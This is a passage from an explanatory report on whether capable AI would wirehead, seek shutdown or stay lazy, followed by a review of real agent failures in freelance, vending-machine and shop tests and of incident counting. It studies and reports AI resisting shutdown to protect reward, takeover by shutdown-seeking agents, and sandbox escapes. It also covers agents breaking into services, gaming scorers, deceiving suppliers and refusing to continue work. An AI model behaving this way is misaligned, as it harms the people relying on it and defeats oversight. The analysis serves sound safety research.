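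The prediction also depends on what the random goal is about. Suppose an agent has ten steps. It can switch itself off at the first step, which leads to one possible history, or stay on and choose between two movements at each of the nine remaining steps, which leads to 512. If every history has an independent random reward, staying on is optimal with probability 512/513. The agent should then perform the sequence of movements with the highest reward, which would look like twitching to an observer. So an agent with a random goal about histories would almost certainly stay on, but would have no particular reason to do anything useful or harmful afterwards.

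### Why trained goals are not random

Real AI systems don't have anything like random goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim they do. Developers choose how to train a model, and the model learns from human writing, in which people generally prefer helping old ladies to robbing them.

In a 2022 essay, Grace suggests that the resulting goals could be quite close to human ones. A system that learns from many examples rarely misses a single essential feature. Image generators that learned faces from photographs, for instance, hardly ever leave off the nose. People once worried that programmers would make this kind of mistake with human values, and that leaving out just one, such as the dislike of boredom, would result in a terrible future. The comparison is more encouraging about whether AI can learn what people value than about whether it will act on those values. Grace allows that a system which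 only pretended to share its developers' goals could have almost any goal.

Shah's example is also much less reassuring for trained agents. Many possible goals would leave an agent twitching or standing in a corner, but developers discard such agents because they earn no reward. The goals that remain are mostly about getting results, and developers increasingly train agents to keep going until they get them. A trained agent is therefore more likely to act on the world than one with a random goal about histories, though the same training may also give it scruples that a random agent would lack.

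How much a system acts on the world depends on what its goal requires. An agent that has learned to keep every hospital ward stocked has to deal with suppliers, lorries and nurses every day, while one that has learned to increase a number in its own records may not need any of them.

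## Whether a system would settle for easy reward, shutdown or little effort

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that searched for discoveries and could change its own rules and goals. When Lenat left it running overnight, he often found in the morning that it had shut itself off. Eurisko had changed its rules so that avoiding errors counted as much as making discoveries, and the surest way to avoid errors was to do nothing. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), cites this as one of the rare real examples of wireheading by a machine.

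A much more capable system might also tamper with its own reward and then stop. It might instead want people to switch it off, or be content with very little effort. These are popular reasons for thinking that powerful AI could turn out idle, and all three depend heavily on the system's exact goals.

### The Lebowski theorem

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach joked that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents this joke as an answer to Bostrom's fear of an AI that fixates on making paperclips. The name comes from the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero does as little as possible.

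In the hospital example, the argument is that an ordering agent clever enough to buy up the region's saline could also find the file that stores its reward and increase the number. Changing the file is far easier, so the agent would do that and leave the saline alone. This argument holds only if the agent wants the reward itself, can reach it, and has nothing left to do once it has the maximum.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, disputes the first of these assumptions with a chess robot that counts its wins in a memory register. A robot whose goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible has no need to play chess, but one whose goal is to win games gains nothing by just increasing the number. In an earlier paper, which Yampolskiy quotes, Omohundro says the second robot would work hard to avoid wireheading, because a future self that spent its time increasing the counter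 would win fewer games. Yudkowsky similarly argues that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he would judge it by his current values.

Yampolskiy replies that no agent can perfectly predict what a change to itself will do. Even an agent that judged such changes correctly 99% of the time would misjudge one in a hundred, and a fast agent could consider a great many. That is a good argument against letting an agent rewrite itself casually, but a careful agent could leave its goals alone whenever it was unsure.

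A defender of the Lebowski theorem has a better answer. Developers reward the robot when the register goes up, so why would it learn to care about chess? If it could learn exactly what counts as really winning, it could presumably also learn what people really mean when they tell it not to hurt anyone, and then it wouldn't be very dangerous.

The second half of that answer leaves out agents that care about the wrong thing in the world. The hospital's agent might have learned to want full shelves, because full shelves coincided with reward during training. Editing its records wouldn't fill any shelves, so it wouldn't wirehead, but it would still hoard saline. A goal has to be about the world to make wireheading unattractive, but it doesn't have to be the right goal.

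### Whether trained agents want reward

Researchers disagree about whether a very capable agent trained on reward will deliberately pursue reward. Michael Cohen argues in *AI X-risk greater than 35%* that it will. Critics think reward shapes an agent's goals without necessarily becoming one of them. One commenter on the essay gives the example of a monk who knows narcotics would feel better than any meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about.

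Cohen replies by imagining an agent that developers repeatedly place in unfamiliar video games, with 50 tries at each. It can do well only if it treats the points as evidence of what counts as success, works out where they come from and then goes after them. Having learned that this works, it would probably try the same approach elsewhere.

This shows that a versatile agent must be able to pursue a score, but not that it will still pursue the score when it could get it without playing. Many people play for points with no wish to edit the scoreboard. The events of 2026 give Cohen some support, though, because many of the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been looking for a way to fool the program that marked their test.

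The two sides may also disagree less about behaviour than they seem to. Quintin Pope, one of the critics, expects an AI to want control of its reward button anyway, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. So both accounts predict tampering. But an agent that tampers to protect its values will then pursue those values rather than sit idle.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out which idealised agents would fool themselves if they could. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the world that the agent can program to change what it observes.

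| Agent | What it wants | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward signal | Yes, to set the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that match its goal | Yes, to show itself those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Yes, to make every observation predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out theories about the world | Not consistently, because the box can't teach it about the world outside |

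The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to having one, and r the average reward it expects without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), since the agent might at best earn full reward in a world with no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

p > 1/(2 − r)

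if not sooner. An agent that earns half the maximum by honest work switches when it is about 67% sure of the box, and one that earns 90% switches at about 91%. Good honest pay delays wireheading in this model but doesn't prevent it.

Ring and Orseau defined the goal-seeking agent's goal entirely in terms of what it observes, so the agent only appears to be a counterexample to Omohundro. It resembles a chess robot whose goal is to see itself winning rather than to win. Hibbard (2013) notes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the delusion box exactly parallels wireheading only for agents with a reward signal, because other agents have none to increase.

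### Why a wireheading agent might not stay idle

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s, in which rats with electrodes in their brains could press a lever to stimulate themselves. They lost interest in food and sex, as the Lebowski theorem would suggest. But they would also cross an electrified grid to reach the lever.

Ring and Orseau reached a similar result when they made their agents mortal by letting the world rewrite the agents' code. In a simplified case, the reward-seeking agent either keeps its own program or becomes a simpleton whose reward is always zero. The box supplies full reward while the program is intact, so the agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can still see danger coming, because it needs to overwrite only its reward, not its other observations. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have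 to overwrite what they observe to benefit from the box, which leaves them unable to see danger. They might therefore look for safety first, and Ring and Orseau suggest they could find it by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

A little arithmetic shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose a wireheading agent receives one unit of reward per period, and after each period there is a chance s that people shut it down. Its expected total is

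1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + … = 1/s

If s is 0.1, the agent can expect 10 units. Cutting s to 0.01 raises this to 100, and cutting it to 0.001 raises it to 1,000. The agent already gets the maximum reward in every period, but it can always gain by making the supply more secure. Idleness also raises s, because the hospital will soon switch off an agent that has stopped ordering gloves.

The agent would use its current beliefs to decide whether to hack those beliefs as well, so that it felt sure of surviving. According to its current beliefs, a false sense of security would do nothing to keep the reward coming.

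Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne built a fuller argument on this incentive in a 2022 paper. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article two of them wrote for The Conversation, explains the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. An agent sees the number through a camera and receives it as reward. Its experience fits two theories equally well, that reward depends on the number on the box and that reward depends on the number the camera sees. A rational agent would test which is right if the test were easy, for example by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, and from then on the agent would care only about what the camera sees.

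The agent would then want the camera to see a 1 forever. More energy could always slightly reduce the risk from asteroids, cosmic rays or human interference, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy there is. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* likens the agent to a heroin addict whose habit doesn't impair their thinking.

The conclusion rests on six assumptions, and Cohen's essay considers how each could fail. For example, an agent that has only known a chessboard may never suspect that a camera or computer exists to tamper with. A pessimistic agent may decline to run the experiment. The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest over resources, and Cohen doesn't claim this for systems that are only as clever as a human.

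A short planning horizon is probably the simplest way to avoid this problem. If the agent values each period's reward at a fraction γ of the previous period's, its expected total becomes 1/(1 − γ(1 − s)).

| Weight on each later period (γ) | Total if s = 0.1 | Total if s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 |

An agent with γ = 0.5 gains only 0.16 units from becoming ten times safer, so it wouldn't give up a fifth of one period's reward for that added safety. Cohen has designed such a short-sighted agent, which works in a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. But many developers want agents that plan for months, and those agents would be in the upper rows of the table.

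Wireheading therefore ends in inaction when an agent wants the reward signal, can reach it, and is either too short-sighted to protect it or too weak to try. The hospital would notice a weak wireheading agent, repair the flaw and start again. A far-sighted and very capable agent would neglect its assigned job but still act to protect the signal.

### Agents that seek shutdown

If an agent instead receives a reward of −1 every period until shutdown, and s is the chance of shutdown in each period, its expected total reward is −1/s. It then does best by getting people to switch it off as soon as possible. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes building an AI whose only final goal is its own shutdown, and mentions constant negative reward as one possible way to do this.

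Goldstein and Robinson propose getting useful work from an AI whose goal is to be shut down by putting obstacles between it and its off button. Developers could keep the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. The AI would do the work as long as it couldn't break the lock. Its goal would also act as a tripwire, because an AI that learned to hack would open the safe and shut down before it hacked anything else.

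Shutdown also has an advantage over other modest goals. An agent that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may make more, check them and guard the pile. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. An agent that wants to shut down can't do any of that once it has succeeded. It also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, because an agent that is still thinking hasn't shut down.

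The agent could still do harm before it shuts down. Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off. The hospital's agent might find that it will run for years if it orders gloves correctly, but be switched off within the hour if it cancels the dialysis fluid. Goldstein and Robinson answer that developers could learn from such a failure and change the agent's surroundings. For example, they could respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, cutting the agent's computing power until it can do almost nothing, without quite turning it off. This seems adequate for their own example, an image generator that makes disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, but less so when the first failure deprives patients of treatment.

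A commenter on a draft by Goldstein and Robinson suggested that an agent that wanted permanent shutdown would have reason to disempower humanity first, because people might restart it. Goldstein and Robinson reply that trying this would be less reliable than pressing the shutdown button.

Whether they are right depends on how capable the agent is. Suppose pressing the button gives it a 99% chance of staying off forever, and pressing it after a successful takeover gives it 99.9%. If a failed takeover means that people never let it shut down, the takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 0.99/0.999, or about 99.1%. Almost no system would have such good odds, but a superintelligent one might. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest that people who caught the agent attempting a takeover could let it shut down immediately. That would end the danger quickly, but if failure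 gives the agent the same 99% chance as pressing the button, it loses nothing by attempting a takeover first.

It is also unclear what the agent should count as itself. Another commenter asked what shutdown would mean for a swarm of programs running on the same model, or for a new model that the first one had trained. An agent that counts every copy as itself has a reason to destroy them all, while one that counts only the running copy can shut down and leave behind successors that try to avoid shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson expect a shutdown-seeking AI to worry about its successors' goals, as people do, and so to make them seek shutdown too. This is plausible for a cautious designer, but a single careless one could produce successors that keep running.

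### Conitzer's safety valve

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) treats shutdown as a backup to other safety methods. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful if it can't shut down. It runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak, with a fast, simple off button just outside it.

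The weak points should match the abilities developers fear. If they worry about the AI getting onto the internet, they can set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can offer puzzles about human psychology that are easier to solve than manipulating a real person.

Conitzer lists ways this could still go badly. The AI might shut itself down by blowing up the world, start other powerful systems to make sure it stays off, or delay while it rearranges things in its favour. Its training might also have taught it to complete every objective it receives, in which case it could put off shutdown until it had done the secondary task as thoroughly as possible.

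Conitzer then asks what it would take to prove that nobody following this scheme ever creates a dangerous AI. The proof needs four assumptions:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers will test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
3. That AI will choose to escape and press the button immediately.
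4. The developers will then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, the proof is short, because the weaker AI always shuts down first and development ends. Conitzer calls them strong and offers them mainly to show what could go wrong. The fourth looks especially doubtful. OpenAI, for example, resumed its cybersecurity tests within days of finding that agents had taken over its package service. A developer whose AI keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, which defeats the purpose of a weak one.

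The scheme can produce harmful idleness even if it works. Hospitals might come to depend on an AI that had failed for years to reach the button, and then one night it could succeed. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves, though a newly published discovery could make an old puzzle easy. The AI might also neglect its work while it looks for a way out. Conitzer thinks developers can make giving up after a short search clearly the AI's best choice.

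A shutdown-seeking system would therefore shut down without doing harm only if the quickest way to do so were harmless and the system didn't care what happened afterwards to its copies or to the people who might restart it. Those conditions are easiest to meet when the system can reach its own off button, but then it would shut itself down before doing any work.

### Laziness

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider whether developers could make AI safe by making it unambitious, since someone who spends all day lying in the sun is unlikely to become a tyrant. They doubt that the laziness would last as the system became more capable.

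A lazy agent can delegate. Just as a person who hates work would be glad to create a tireless servant, a lazy ordering agent might write a second program to do all its ordering, and that program need not be lazy. Even an agent that didn't mind working might find building a servant as easy as doing the job.

Greater ability also reduces the effort that ambitious goals require. Yudkowsky and Soares describe asking people who say they have no grand ambitions whether they would have a reliable genie wipe out malaria. A lazy person may accept, because the wish takes no effort. An agent with several goals can likewise have a reason to act even when only one of them is unsatisfied.

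Developers could try to train an AI to be lazy by penalising it whenever it did more than a task needed. Companies probably wouldn't, since lazy AI is less profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even a large international effort would produce only a superficial fix, which would fail by the time the system was capable enough to cure cancer. They think machinery that pushes the world in some direction is simpler and more stable than machinery that pushes a little, stops, and never builds anything that pushes harder.

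This last argument is a prediction, which Yudkowsky and Soares support with a general lesson they draw from past research rather than with an experiment. Their case is strong for an agent that merely dislikes effort, but weaker for one that has little left to want. They acknowledge that being lazy isn't the same as being easily satisfied.

### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough, whereas a maximiser looks for the best one. A limited goal doesn't by itself make an agent a satisficer. For example, Goldstein and Robinson's paperclip maker has made a million paperclips and is 99.999% sure that it has at least a thousand. If checking again would make it 99.9999% sure, its expected utility would rise by 0.000009, so a maximiser with nothing else to do would check again.

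A small penalty for effort would stop this extra checking. If every action carries a penalty of 0.0001, the extra check isn't worth making. But the penalty must also cover the actions of any helpers. Otherwise, an agent that was only 99% sure, and so still had up to 0.01 to gain, might accept a 0.0001 penalty to build a helper that keeps checking without any penalty.

Suppose instead that the hospital's agent accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of keeping the wards supplied with gloves until Friday. Ordering from the usual supplier qualifies, so the agent places the order and stops. Taking over the glove factory would also qualify, and the rule doesn't favor either plan, but an agent that considers ordinary plans first will find the usual supplier before the takeover. On harder tasks, few ordinary plans may be good enough. A satisficer told to cure cancer could have only drastic plans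 to choose from, so Yudkowsky and Soares's worry about systems that are both lazy and very useful applies more strongly to such tasks.

The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer that would make drastic plans less likely. It takes a range of actions a person might take, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from, say, the best 1%. If one in a million of the original actions would be catastrophic, the quantilizer picks a catastrophic one at most one time in 10,000, because narrowing the choice to 1% can multiply the risk by no more than 100. Cohen recommends Taylor's paper in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, but worries in the essay that quantilizers may never become very capable. The worry makes sense, since a method that stays close to what people might do will rarely find something nobody would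 have thought of.

An agent will stop once it is satisfied if its goal can be finished, it accepts being nearly certain of success, and it leaves nothing running. Goldstein and Robinson think goals with a deadline may be especially resistant to entrenchment. If the goal is to keep wards supplied with gloves until Friday, nothing the agent does after Friday can affect whether it succeeded. But an agent that isn't sure of the date might carry on. Asking for exactly 1,000 boxes instead of at least 1,000 removes the reason to keep ordering more, though the agent could still keep counting them to make sure.

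## Unproductive and idle behaviour in working AI agents

Lazy and self-satisfied AI systems are still mostly theoretical. Agents in use today also fail to get anything done, but usually for more ordinary reasons. They repeat a step that isn't working, stop early, drift onto another task, or present half-finished work as complete.

### Freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents can finish jobs that people have already done for money. It uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, including video games, product designs, architectural drawings and data analysis. Each project has a brief, the files needed for the job, and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while a few took over 100 hours.

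An agent receives the same brief and files as a human professional. Three people then compare the two results and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects, or about six. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also reports 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been very fast, but the best agent still fails on nearly six projects in ten.

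Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 of the 2025 judgements. The shares add up to more than 100% because one piece of work can have several problems.

| Problem | Share of AI work affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | An 8-second video when the client wanted 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
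| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

Most of these are unproductive failures, though a client could probably have salvaged some of the rejected work. The agents often couldn't check their work, especially when checking meant walking through a building plan or playing a game. For example, an agent that can't watch its own video won't notice that it lasts only eight seconds. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 "questions and verifies its own work", which may explain part of the improvement since then.

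The index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. It also tests one project at a time, so it doesn't show whether an agent can keep something running for months.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine and $500, and charged them $2 a day. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by e-mail, have the machine refilled and set prices. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages.

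The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and unsold stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and each model, on average, stopped making sales before its run ended.

The cause was often trivial. A supplier's e-mail gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to refill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person would have looked again in the afternoon. The agents did stranger things:

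- Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, and refused every reminder to carry on.
- OpenAI's o3-mini wrote that it was moving to the next day but no longer used the tool that would do so. It continued like this for about 1,300 messages.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, too early, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It sent daily threats, which ended with one second's notice to pay $30,926.50.
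- Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that the business had failed and begged for something else to do. Hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on an old e-mail, refilled the machine and made some sales.

One small misunderstanding could lead to several kinds of failure. The o3-mini run was unproductive, and the Sonnet run ended up idle. Haiku's threats would have been an incoherent failure if the supplier had been real.

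The evidence suggests that limited memory was not why the agents stopped selling. Across nine models, the day an agent's memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the day its sales stopped (0.17), and in a separate experiment agents with more memory did worse. Another experiment removed the daily fee, which should have made the task easier, but GPT-4o mini sold no more than before because it kept getting stuck waiting for the next day. A loop explains this behaviour more simply than a preference for rest does.

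These models are now old. A harder version of the test runs for a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished it with an average of $15,515, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. That is roughly a quarter of the $63,000 or so that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, as reported by the research organisation Epoch AI.

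Agents can also keep a business going but run it worse than a very simple program would. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five agents on a network of vending machines, where every refill required a paid visit and warehouse stock earned nothing until it reached a shelf. Four of the five did worse than a fixed stock-control rule.

### Real shops

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model lost money, staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

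Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second attempt with newer Claude models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks became rare. Making the agent look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped a lot. Staff could still fool it. When asked to agree months ahead on a price for a large quantity of onions, it was ready to sign until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

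Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a chief executive, another Claude agent, to impose discipline. The chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused. Staff sometimes arrived to find that the two agents had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange they congratulated each other on sales of $527 and an "infinite pipeline". This was a fairly pure case of unproductive failure, since both agents were busy but neither was running the shop. Two copies of one model are also badly placed to notice when the other has strayed from its task.

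Agents haven't yet had much success running whole businesses of their own. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a reporter's September visit to a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and try to make a profit in the real world. Eight of the businesses listed in early December 2026 had each made between zero and four sales and lost between $18 and $503. Many businesses started by people also begin this way, so it's too early to conclude much.

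### Agents without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) studied agents that had no assigned task. Szeider ran six models three times each and told them that they could do what they wanted. They could save notes and send messages to a human operator, but they couldn't act on anything else. Each time an agent finished a response, the software started it again with its earlier notes, for ten cycles.

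None of the 18 agents settled into doing nothing. Seven gave themselves projects, four ran experiments on themselves, and seven philosophised about their own nature. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 chose philosophy every time.

One o3 agent read about how ants find food, invented a route-finding method in which simulated ants also leave warnings, and wrote a program to test it. It had no way to run the program, so it worked through the code by hand and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by rereading its notes instead, and spent the last cycle designing a better experiment.

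This is weak evidence that agents are naturally industrious. The agents were told that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and must choose what to explore, which is close to giving them a task. Ten cycles is also a short run, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept writing messages about the vending machine for a long time before it stopped.

No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. This is only slight evidence against the idea that agents seek power whatever they are doing, because an agent writing about the nature of its own memory has little use for more power. The agents were idle in the sense that they acted only on their own notes, but this wasn't a failure, because nobody had asked them for anything.

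Conversations between two models can be less varied when the models have no task. The exchanges between the shopkeeper and its chief executive reminded Anthropic of the "spiritual bliss attractor state" described in its Claude 4 safety report, in which two Claude models left to talk freely tended to drift into spiritual themes. An attractor is a state that a system tends to fall into from many starting points. Such a conversation is harmless in a test, but a company that leaves two agents to coordinate overnight could pay for a lot of unproductive text.

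Anthropic eventually stopped the night-time chats with firmer instructions. This was easy because the problem was so obvious.

### Why idle systems tend to disappear

If a hospital's ordering agent stops ordering, the wards run out of gloves and someone complains. The vendor then retrains the agent, or the hospital buys a different one. But an agent that hides shortages may stay in use for years. So even if most failures are initially cases of idleness, the failures that remain after testing and sales could be mostly of other kinds.

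Suppose a developer's new agent would fail in 1,000 ways (an invented number), and testing catches some kinds of failure more easily than others.

| Failure | Before testing | Share caught | Left afterwards | Share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle or plainly stuck | 800 | 95% | 40 | 26% |
| Poor work that looks finished | 150 | 50% | 75 | 48% |
| Harmful action that the agent hides | 50 | 20% | 40 | 26% |

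Testing makes every kind of failure rarer, but it also reduces idle failures from 80% of the total to 26% and raises hidden harmful actions from 5% to 26%. Each kind's final share is proportional to f(1 − c), where f is its initial share and c is the probability that it gets caught. The only assumption required is that idleness is easier to catch.

In early 2025, bad runs in the vending machine trials typically ended in a stall or a meltdown. In September 2026 the newest models kept trading all year, but Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. In a competitive version of the test, Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers and broke 11 truces with other agents,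 according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six games.

The comparison is imperfect because the newer test has dishonest suppliers and offers more chances to cheat. Dishonesty also doesn't reliably increase earnings, since Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers and still earned less than Opus 5.

Choosing agents by their earnings could favour bad behaviour, though. Andon Labs had seen deception and power-seeking in earlier Claude models. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no sign of either in Opus 4.8, but that model also made less money, so a customer who looked only at earnings would have preferred a less honest agent.

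### Training for persistence

Developers also train agents not to give up, because customers want agents that finish long jobs. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as able to work on ambiguous problems for days while coordinating hundreds of helper agents. OpenAI said when it introduced GPT-6 Astra that earlier models sometimes treated a user's mid-task correction as a new goal and dropped the original request, and that Astra does this less. Both improvements make unproductive failure less likely.

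In its report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI concludes that persistence is valuable but can make misalignment worse. Its models rarely gave up on a task in the security test. The longer they worked and the harder the task was, the more likely they were to use an improvised message board and join the attack.

Something similar had happened in May, two months before the break-in. An agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible because the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into the service that supplied its software packages. Ideally, it would have stopped and reported that it couldn't open the files, but a careless scorer would have recorded that as giving up.

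Training sometimes rewarded this kind of persistence. Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular value, but the site had no setting for that. It discovered that its browser had unrestricted control of the machine, used this to give itself full access, changed the time, and earned a reward. OpenAI's later review found that such probing became more common during part of one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

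An agent that is never rewarded for reporting that a task is impossible is unlikely to learn to do so. Developers could reward honest reports of failure, but they would then have to distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones. Otherwise, the agent could get easy reward by giving up on difficult tasks.

### Poor work that passes inspection

Selection removes failures that people notice, but inactive failures can go unnoticed too. In the invented example, almost half of what remained after testing was poor work that looked finished. This is the main weakness in the argument that surviving failures will mostly be purposeful.

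Many of the failures in the Remote Labor Index in 2025 were easy to spot, such as empty files. The evaluators could also compare the AI's work with a professional's version of the same job, which ordinary clients don't have. They agreed with one another 94% of the time and spent an average of 11 minutes on each judgement, for projects that had taken people an average of 29 hours. Even so, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked all the AI work that had passed. They expect evaluators to agree less often as the work becomes more complex, unless the evaluators have more experience and time.

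As agents improve, empty files will probably disappear first. The remaining errors will be ones like a wrong load calculation in a well-presented set of plans. The client may accept and pay for the plans without noticing the mistake, then order more.

Training has the same problem as the client if the scoring program can't distinguish good work from work that only looks good, which often takes less effort to produce. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and earned full credit. Its submission was perfect but gave no evidence that the agent could do the task. OpenAI says it has fixed the vast majority of the tricks like this that it has observed, but there may be others it hasn't observed.

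This could do serious harm when the job is AI safety research. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw. A good test would find the flaw 90% of the time, a poor one would find it only 30% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw falls to about 1% with the good test but only to about 7% with the poor one. The reported result would be the same in both cases, so a developer who mistook the poor test for the good one would underestimate the danger nearly sevenfold.

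The agent that wrote the poor test needn't have had an unwanted goal. It may have run out of ideas, tested only the easy cases and written a confident summary. Nobody sends back a safety report that finds no problems, as a client would a bad video, so the error may come to light only after the model is in use. Automated safety checks can run normally and still reach the wrong answer, as the monitors did on a small scale when they accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

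Developers can check some of this work by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many the agents find. But this measures only how well agents find the kinds of flaw developers thought to plant. An agent that recognised the planted flaws could also work harder on those and do poorly on the rest.

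## How to compare the likelihood and cost of each failure

An agent that spends an afternoon comparing glove suppliers without ordering any gloves has failed, and so has an agent that erases a hospital's patient records. Simply counting failures would give the two equal weight. To compare them, you need to know how often each kind of failure happens and how much harm it does, and nobody has measured either for the worst failures.

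### What incident counts leave out

Two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, hold thousands of incidents gathered from the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things, which can be written as a product:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

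If the number of reported AI incidents doubles, it could mean that AI has become twice as dangerous, that it has twice as many users, or that reporters are twice as interested in it.

One entry can also cover many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Some of the 2025 entries covered many cases, so the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

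Counts of failures usually come without the number of uses, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Cyera, which sells data-security software, counts 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. The failure rate would be one in 5,300 tasks if the agents had done a million tasks, and one in 5.3 million if they had done a billion.

Companies can make better estimates from their own logs. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. Even that rate is hard to interpret, because a model could reach a real organisation only if its test had an internet connection. The rate among connected runs was presumably higher.

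Some failures are much more likely than others to be recorded in an incident database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources favour acute and alarming events. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report, and neither do agents that achieve nothing.

Coverage also depends on who built the system. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, says that databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Coverage can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual incidents become less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. It says the loss of newsworthiness probably has a much larger effect.

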